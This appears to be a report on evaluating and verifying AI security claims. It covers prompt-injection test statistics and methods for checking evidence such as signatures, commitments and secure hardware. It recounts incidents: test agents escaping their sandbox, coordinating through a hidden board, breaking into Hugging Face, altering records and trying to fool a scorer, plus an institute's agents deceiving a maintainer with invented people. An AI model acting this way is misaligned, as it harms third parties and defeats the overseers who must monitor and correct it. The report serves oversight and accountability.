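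These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often false. If a tester writes 30 hostile messages and makes ten slight variations of each, the assistant will tend to respond similarly to variations of the same message. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations in each group and ρ measures how similar their results are. With ten variations and a ρ of only 0.1, the 300 trials contain about as much information as 158 independent ones.

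Kaur counts 100 messages from one expert as a single trial when the expert adjusts each message after seeing the last response. A second trial would require someone else to start again without knowing what the first expert had learned.

Choosing what to count needs the same care. Kaur points out that Anthropic, in its report on Claude 2, sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response to 4 of the prompts. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

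An average success rate across many scenarios can overstate the risk from repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts. The attacks probably worked easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. So the 99% figure for 500 emails applies to a message with a steady 1% success rate, and would be too high for a set of messages whose success rates vary but average 1%.

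A clean result also needs evidence that the test could have caught the leak. If the tester set up the dummy account incorrectly and the assistant couldn't find the salary file, all 299 trials would be clean. Kaur recommends a positive control, meaning a system known to have the problem. Here the obvious control is the unrepaired assistant, run with the same inbox and message. Outsiders usually lose access to it after the update, so the developer would have to keep a copy available for testing.

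### Why the bound covers only the attacks tested

The developer's repair could have been a filter that recognises the reported message. In that case, 299 clean trials of the same message would show that the filter works, but a reworded message might still get the salary file on the first attempt. The 1% bound applies only to the messages in the test and others drawn in the same way. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result places no limit on harm in real use unless something connects the test inputs to the real ones, because the harmful cases could all be among inputs the test rarely samples. Attackers make this worse by searching for those cases.

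The result of a test also depends on the attackers' skill. OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers on a copy of the Gray Swan contest, using GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. A developer who had hired only the human testers could have reported no successful attack in most scenarios.

Participants in the contest showed no sign of running out of attacks. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so it is risky to treat each reported message as a separate problem.

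A reasonable test of the repair would therefore start with the original message, then try rewordings and other routes, such as attachments and calendar invitations. Finally, people who know how the repair works would try to get around it. A filter that blocks only the reported wording would probably fail at the second step. A rule that the assistant must ask before sending any file outside the company should do much better, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

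Even when every attack in a varied test fails, the test only puts an upper bound on the attack success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound is about 2.3% for scenarios and attackers of that kind. That is a good result, though the headline is more optimistic than this bound justifies. The safeguards contributed to the result, since Anthropic measured a 3.70% success rate without them.

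### Why published attack success rates are hard to compare

Developers now publish many attack success rates, often without enough detail to tell what they counted. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which attackers given 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time against Opus 4.5. The attack success rate for the same model in Gray Swan's public contest was 0.5%.

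| Model and test | What the rate counts | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, public contest | Successes as a share of all attempts, including experiments | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | At least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.8, coding | Single attempts, without and with safeguards | 7.03%, 2.09% | VentureBeat |
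| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | Single queries | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan attack set | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan attack set | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Much of the variation in attack success rates comes from the choice of attacks. Most attempts in a public contest are experiments that fail, whereas a curated set contains only attacks that have already worked against some model. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their curated set, the success rate rose from 8.5% to 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.5% to 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

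An earlier contest shows the same effect on a larger scale. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, about 3% of which succeeded. Ten attempts with a selected set of those attacks were enough to produce almost every forbidden behaviour in most of the models.

The number of attempts makes almost as much difference. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that compared two ways of attacking a model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 attempts at each request, and the second got one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better. The researchers argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately.

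The last two rows of the table aren't directly comparable because they used different Gray Swan attack sets. Both tests allowed 15 attempts, but OpenAI's used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's used 1,130, according to TechFeed. The results therefore don't establish that attackers are about four times as likely to beat GPT-6 Astra as Opus 5. OpenAI's comparison with its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more reliable because it used the same 1,810 attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 27.0%.

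Even one developer's reports can't always be compared with each other. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them, and it cautions that scores from previous reports are generally not comparable with new ones. Both decisions are sensible, but a regulator checking a claim of steady improvement over three years would have no consistent measure to use.

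Regular public contests help to keep tests difficult. According to the developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its contest several times, most recently in August 2026, with partners including the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers. Adding new scenarios each time changes the test, so organisers who do this would need to run old and new models on the same edition to show a trend.

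None of these figures measures the chance that a particular company will lose data. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about OpenAI's rates, which describe attacks in test environments. The law firm considering the email assistant would learn more from a test with its own configuration and permissions than from any row in the table.

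### Checking evidence without publishing it

A complete test artifact for the salary leak would also show people how to steal salary files. Gray Swan handled this problem by publishing its test environment without the attack messages. It also published 95 attacks on an open model, all of which had failed against every closed model. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and government testing institutes in the UK and US received everything. The public can repeat the procedure but has to rely on those institutes to check the full results.

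Several techniques can reduce how much an outsider has to take on trust, but they differ considerably in what they prove and how close they are to everyday use.

A developer can digitally sign a file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Model signing applies this to the files that make up a model. The person checking has to trust that the developer guarded the secret key and that the public key is genuine. Signing requires few resources and is already in use. NVIDIA, for example, signs models in its public catalogue.

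A signature works well for a model that people download, but users of the hosted email assistant have no model file to check. Signing a test report stops the developer from later denying or quietly editing it, but a false report can still have a valid signature.

**Hash commitments.** A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. A developer can publish the hash of a secret document now, which takes almost no effort, and release the document later. Readers can then hash the document and check that the result matches. If the contents are short enough to guess, the developer should add random text before hashing, or someone could discover them by hashing guesses until one matches.

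At least one AI developer, Anthropic, publishes commitments for undisclosed vulnerabilities. It made the first in April 2026, when more than 99% of the vulnerabilities its Mythos Preview model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 entries. Withdrawn entries stay on the list, which makes it harder for the company to drop an embarrassing one.

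The ledger covers vulnerabilities in other people's open-source software, and no AI developer appears to have published a similar one for flaws in its own models. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so a reader who wants independent proof of a date needs an old copy of the page.

Commitments could be more useful for test plans. Suppose the email developer runs a 100-trial test ten times and publishes only the best result. Even if the message still works 1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten tests will record no successes. Publishing a hash of the messages, the number of trials and the rule for success before starting would make it much harder to choose a favourable test afterwards. The developer could still commit to several plans and reveal only one, so readers would need to see every commitment it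 had made.

An append-only log uses cryptography to link each entry to the earlier ones, so anyone who kept a record of the log's earlier state can detect a deletion or change. Browsers use such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. As long as independent people keep monitoring the log, they can confirm that an entry existed by a certain date and hasn't been rewritten, but not that the entry was true or that the developer recorded every test. The main cost is running the log and paying people to monitor it.

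Apple publishes the software releases for its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle some AI requests from iPhones, in a public append-only log. A phone sends data only to a server that can show it is running a listed release. If the email developer used a similar log and check, users could confirm that the repaired version was the one reading their mail, but they would still need a test to know whether the repair worked.

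**Tests in secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area designed to keep even the machine's owner from inspecting it. The processor produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it loaded. A tester could load the secret attack messages into this area and the developer could load the secret model, and only the score would come out. The attestation would show that a particular test program had run on a particular model.

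Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker and design, and researchers have broken into such hardware several times. Both sides would also have to check that the test program was sound and that the tested model was the one in service. The method requires suitable chips and specialist engineering, and it usually runs somewhat slower. A 2025 research prototype called Attestable Audits ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way, but developers don't yet routinely support their security claims with such tests.

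The underlying technology has attracted considerable interest. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Secure hardware for AI came fourth in importance, mainly as a way to protect models and data from theft, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh. Several authors work for a company that sells security assessments, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

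**Zero-knowledge proofs** let a developer prove mathematically that a model with a published hash produced a certain output from a certain input, without revealing the model. Anyone checking the proof has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip maker. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that such a proof could confirm that a secret model leaked information, but they consider the field to be at an early stage.

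The obstacle is computing time. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than today's leading models. At that speed, proving 299 trials would take about three days. Newer systems may well be faster, but no major developer appears to have used one to support a claim about a repaired flaw. The proof would also cover only the model's output, so someone would still have to show that the mail software acted on it in the usual way.

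The least technical and most common option is to use an outside tester under confidentiality. The tester signs an agreement, receives access that the public doesn't have, and publishes a conclusion without the attack messages. OpenAI's result on the 1,810 attacks came from an evaluation by Gray Swan. This arrangement provides no mathematical proof, so readers have to trust the tester's skill and independence. They should ask who paid and whether the contract allowed the tester to publish unfavorable results.

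A person can, however, judge things that no cryptographic method can. Kaur argues that independent evaluators' distinctive job should be to decide whether a test was good enough to support the developer's claim. A competent tester would notice that the salary file was missing from the dummy account, or that all 299 messages were nearly the same.

Skilled reviewers are scarce and their time is expensive. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce the bugs its models find in open-source software. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them, but nearly 38,000 candidates had entered the queue. Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

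For the email assistant, an outside tester could commit to a plan, run it on the old and new versions, and sign the result. The law firm would then have good evidence about the version tested. The next update could undo the repair, so someone would need to repeat the test after every release. OpenAI already does something like this when it checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, though it runs those checks itself.

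## Evidence from incidents

Resending the hostile message can show whether the email assistant still leaks files, but an investigator needs records from the time to learn what the assistant did on the morning of the leak, whether it sent out anything else, and when the developer first had reason to suspect a problem. The developer usually holds most of those records.

### What each record can answer

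In an AI agent, a model takes actions through software tools, often over many steps. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises organisations to check whether their logs would let them reconstruct an agent's instructions, tools, credentials, outside contacts and approvals, and anything the agent left behind. The main records for the salary leak might look like this (the details are invented).

| Record | Question it helps to answer | In the salary leak |
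|---|---|---|
| Prompts and system instructions | What had people asked the system to do? | The user asked only for a summary of the morning's mail |
| Transcript | What did the model read and write, and what reasons did it give? | The model read the stranger's paragraph and treated it as a request |
| Tool records | Which actions did the software carry out? | A file search, then an outgoing message with an attachment |
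| Timestamps | In what order did things happen? | The file left four seconds after the assistant opened the email |
| Network and mail-server logs | Where did the data go? | One message to an outside address |
| Alerts and staff messages | Who knew, and when? | An automatic warning that nobody read for two days |
| The model, with the same version and settings | Would it do the same again, and under what conditions? | Repeated tests on a dummy account |

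Keeping several kinds of incident record helps because they can conflict. A transcript might contain the words "file sent" even though the mail server rejected the message. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this chain of thought is often the only direct evidence of why an agent did something. But it is the model's own output, and it may leave out whatever actually led to the action.

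### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can exploit a known vulnerability in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open access to the internet. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. While looking for another way to pass, agents found that they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They also used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that some users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had left exposed. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took private data and code.

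Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI asked it to. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

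This match is some of the best evidence in the case because each company collected its records before either knew the two investigations were connected, so neither could have shaped its records to fit the other's. The match also depended, more or less, on a lucky phone call. Hugging Face's first public notice didn't include the server name or the storage account. If it had already found them by then, sharing them through a common channel might have let OpenAI recognise its own server a few days earlier.

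Parts of the incident now have shared identifiers. OpenAI identifies one of the Artifactory flaws its agents exploited as CVE-2026-66384, and Willison (2026) points to Artifactory release notes that list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI. But these identifiers cover only bugs in Artifactory, and agents trying as hard to pass the test might have escaped through another program.

### How the accounts differ

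Hugging Face worked from its own platform's logs and logs recovered from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 events. At that point the company didn't know whether the attacker was using a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted one that anyone could download. Most of the agents turned out to be running on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

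Hugging Face published a fuller timeline in late July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The summary refers throughout to "the agent", as if there were only one, but the outside investigators later counted about 700 agents in the attack. The agents coordinated through a message board on OpenAI's network that Hugging Face could not see.

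The accounts also disagree about what the agents were trying to get. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym, so Hugging Face concluded that they had come to steal the solutions. OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) instead conclude from the agents' transcripts that the agents probably attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer would check their submissions. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task. They didn't just submit it, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and the agents could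 have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The investigators' explanation is more convincing, since agents that could already generate the answers would gain little by stealing them. That explanation may not apply to all 700, and an agent's written reasoning isn't conclusive. If the agents were trying to get solutions, OpenAI could help prevent a repeat by storing them more securely, but that would leave the main problem in place if the agents were trying to fool a scorer because their tasks were impossible.

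There is good evidence that impossible tasks played a large part. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), though some of those may just be very hard. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198.

Only OpenAI could describe what its own staff had known, and its report includes some unflattering details. Staff traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, made repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident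 response had not understood the significance of the message board at the time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

On its own, the statement that OpenAI "detected suspicious activity on 19 July" gives a different impression. The fuller account is to OpenAI's credit, but outsiders have no staff messages or alert records to check it against, and the outside investigation did not cover how OpenAI responded.

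OpenAI also claims that its commercial products are much safer than the test set-up. It reports that, in preliminary experiments after the incident, the instructions and surrounding software from its products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that an automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Both results are plausible, because the agents in the incident ran with many safeguards switched off. But both results come from OpenAI's own tests, and the outside investigators had agreed not to assess safeguards.

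### What the outside investigators did

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, what reasoning they gave, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of ExploitGym contributed.

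The investigation relied mainly on two sources, a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that grew as the investigation went on. The copy had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. Once reassembled, the entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence; the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day |
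| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The main types of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, partly overlapping with the earlier set; about 1,300 in all | The history of the agents' large joint projects, and the discovery that agents had altered some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. This is a natural way to start, but it is a bit like investigating the email assistant by reading only the sessions in which it sent out a salary file. An investigator would learn how those leaks happened, but would miss the sessions in which the assistant sent out other files, and might never learn what led up to the leaks.

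The first set was incomplete even for the attack itself. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and found 15 related to Hugging Face. They could match only three of those to an author in the transcripts, though OpenAI later matched six with a more careful search. OpenAI then repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

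For the last visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule to select transcripts. It searched the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July for a piece of text that marked use of the main message board, and handed over the 1,196 that matched. An outsider can judge this rule without knowing how the attack worked. The matches also included transcripts from agents that had used the board for other purposes.

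The wider data considerably changed the investigators' account of the attack. They could now match most messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that the attack had grown out of one of several large projects to fool the scorer, some involving hundreds of agents. They had previously taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of these projects, but it was the name of an agent. A later agent that took over its work had given hundreds of assignments to others. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

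The second set contained only agents that had used the board, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to the tens of thousands of agents in the test, most of which may never have found the board. To estimate how often an agent goes wrong in this way, an outsider would also need data on the other agents, but OpenAI asked the investigators to leave out some of the relevant numbers.

### Checking that the records were complete

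The investigators wanted evidence that the new set wasn't missing important agents. They drew another 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI model search the transcripts for each author. It found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. For about six more, it found an agent that had probably written the message but couldn't find the moment of posting, in most cases because that part of the transcript was missing. Only one message had no identifiable author in the data. (The table of results adds up to 101, so one of the counts is presumably off by one.)

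From this, Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their data had produced well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. One miss in 100 gives a best estimate of 99%, but the sample is small. By the same kind of calculation that gives an upper bound for clean trials, missing agents could have sent up to about 4.7% of the messages. The sample therefore supports "over 95%" at the usual level of confidence, but little more.

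The check covers only agents that posted on this board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory. The investigators' understanding was consistent with that, although they didn't examine it carefully. Agents also exchanged some information through outside services. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting anything would not appear in a sample of messages. Including the first set of transcripts helped with this gap, because OpenAI had selected them by signs of the attack.

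The investigators had a transcript for nearly every agent, but the transcripts were also incomplete. Some ended too early, and others had gaps where an agent's computing environment had restarted. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is very good coverage for a general account of the attack. It is less reassuring for checking whether a particular file went to a particular person, because the answer could easily be in the missing part.

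The investigators had much less evidence from before 7 July. OpenAI replaced Artifactory with an empty copy on 6 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before then. They had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old system's storage, so more of the earlier evidence may still exist.

### Whether the records were accurate

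About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had altered. The investigators found only alterations that were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a successful alteration might be designed to escape detection.

OpenAI's report sounds more reassuring. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two reports may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may have missed something. Outsiders can't tell which, because the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

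The message board had a similar problem, because agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators saw only failed attempts to do this and think it unlikely that agents changed much. An append-only log would have made later deletions detectable, but the best protection is a second set of records on a system the agent can't reach, ideally one owned by someone else. Hugging Face's logs served this purpose for part of the attack.

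The investigators had to work out even the order of events, because the transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that recovering those times would take too long. The investigators therefore found moments when an agent had checked the clock and estimated the times in between. They tested this method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times, and it was usually accurate. A developer could avoid this problem by saving a timestamp with every action.

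A larger uncertainty is that people read very little of the evidence. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access. This was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

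Hugging Face also needed AI to read its logs, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own servers. The METR and Redwood team ran into the same kind of filter until OpenAI switched it off for them. An investigator who relies on the developer for both the records and the model used to read them has one less way to catch a mistake. Rerunning a sample of the analysis on another company's model would be a useful check, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that a suitable model exists.

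The most serious gap was that the investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. There are obvious safety reasons for doing this to a model that has just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test what the records can't show, such as whether clearer instructions would have stopped the attack or whether the model would have done something worse in other circumstances.

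### The terms of access

METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe what was missing. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

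OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

Critics have argued that the investigation wasn't independent enough. OpenAI chose the dates, had to agree to the questions and controlled what the investigators could publish. It could also decline to invite them again, which gave them a reason not to offend it. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's network. Some critics thought the team should have publicly withdrawn when it couldn't study how the message boards began. Others wanted something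 closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and doesn't need the airline's permission to publish.

Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement, arguing that it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened. They describe OpenAI as forthcoming and think the exercise sets a strong precedent. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

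The way the data expanded supports their case. After the first visit, the investigators told OpenAI that it could give them broader data or they would publish with a clear warning that their data was incomplete. OpenAI initially chose the warning because collecting the data would take time. After the investigators' second draft said that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI gathered the larger set and invited them back. Being free to publish the limitations seems to have given the investigators some influence, even though they had no power to demand records.

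The critics are right, however, that the report has limited uses. It is strong evidence of what the agents did during one week in July, and it contradicts OpenAI's own account on at least one important point, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI simply dictated it. But it gives almost no independent evidence about whether OpenAI should have acted sooner or whether its repairs will work, which a sceptical customer would most want to check. A developer with more to hide could also refuse access, unless the law gave an authority the power to require it.

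### An incident at a government institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from the leading developers, had an incident of its own later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

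AISI could reconstruct events much more easily because it had run the tests itself and could review all 122 runs, using automatic scans and expert reading. It could also state how many runs went as intended, which can't be determined from the published accounts of the OpenAI incident. The count of 19 still isn't a good measure of how often models behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent.

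The records left some of the same questions open. The evidence in the transcripts is mixed, so AISI can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it treated the situation as part of the exercise. The answers affect what to conclude about the model, because an agent that mistakes real people for characters in a test has a different problem from one that knowingly deceives them.

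AISI first noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw in network logs that data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It shut down the tests within about an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. AISI acknowledges that its monitoring wasn't designed to watch the tests as they ran, and that better monitoring could have caught the problem sooner. It also admits that mistakes in some task instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the rules. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

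AISI doesn't sell the models, so it has less reason than a developer to play down what they did. But it has a reputation as a careful tester to protect, and its statement that it found no real-world harm rests on its own investigation. GitHub, which hosted the software project, and the maintainer who rejected the code also hold some of the evidence. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left online, which was sensible because some of it was malicious, but the public can no longer examine the originals.

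AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the scope. If the review covers only the agents' behaviour, AISI's account of its own decisions will remain as hard to check as OpenAI's.

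## What regulators receive and can check

The METR and Redwood investigators saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A regulator can have a legal right to information, and the EU and three US states now have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. But the regulator mostly gets the developer's own account, and only if the event meets the definition in the relevant law. The salary leak would meet almost none of these laws' definitions.

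### Which events count

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The definition is the same, almost word for word, in the copy of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers four kinds of event:

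- Someone gets at a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

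A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of a few things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

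The duty falls only on "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds products on somebody else's model is not one, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The email assistant's developer is therefore probably exempt, whatever its product does. Outsiders may struggle to work out who is covered, since usually only the developer knows how much computing it used. The California Department of Technology has to review these definitions every year and consider whether people other than the developer could verify who meets them.

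The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

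The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require a report under the fundamental-rights category only for significant interference with people's rights on a large scale, although the category looks broad enough to include a leak of private data. The draft's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. A leak of one company's salary file would probably not qualify.

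Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies much of the detail for models. The Code also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

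### The duties side by side

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable belief | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
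| Recipient | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Required content | Draft template with five sections | Template with nine fields | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same four items | Date, why it qualifies, short description |
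| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect confidential information | Same | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Power to demand evidence | Documents, data and sometimes source code | Information and access to the model | None specific to incident reports | None specific yet, but the office can make rules | Redacted audit reports |
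| In force | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts. Before the delay, the European Commission's consultation notice, *AI Act* (2025), gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73 reports. The notice came with draft guidance and a draft form, open for comment until November 2025, so the details taken from them here could differ in a final version. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the draft form's five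 sections, which begin with administrative information and data about the system.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to ordinary vulnerability reporting. It applies to software and devices sold in the EU, with no general exemption for AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must also send more detail within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The Act covers an online service only when it is the remote part of a product that can't work without it. An email assistant with an app to install would probably be covered, but one used only through a website probably wouldn't be. The Commission accepts in draft guidance that this Act and Article 73 of the AI Act may overlap, and leaves the details for later.

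### The Commission's form, field by field

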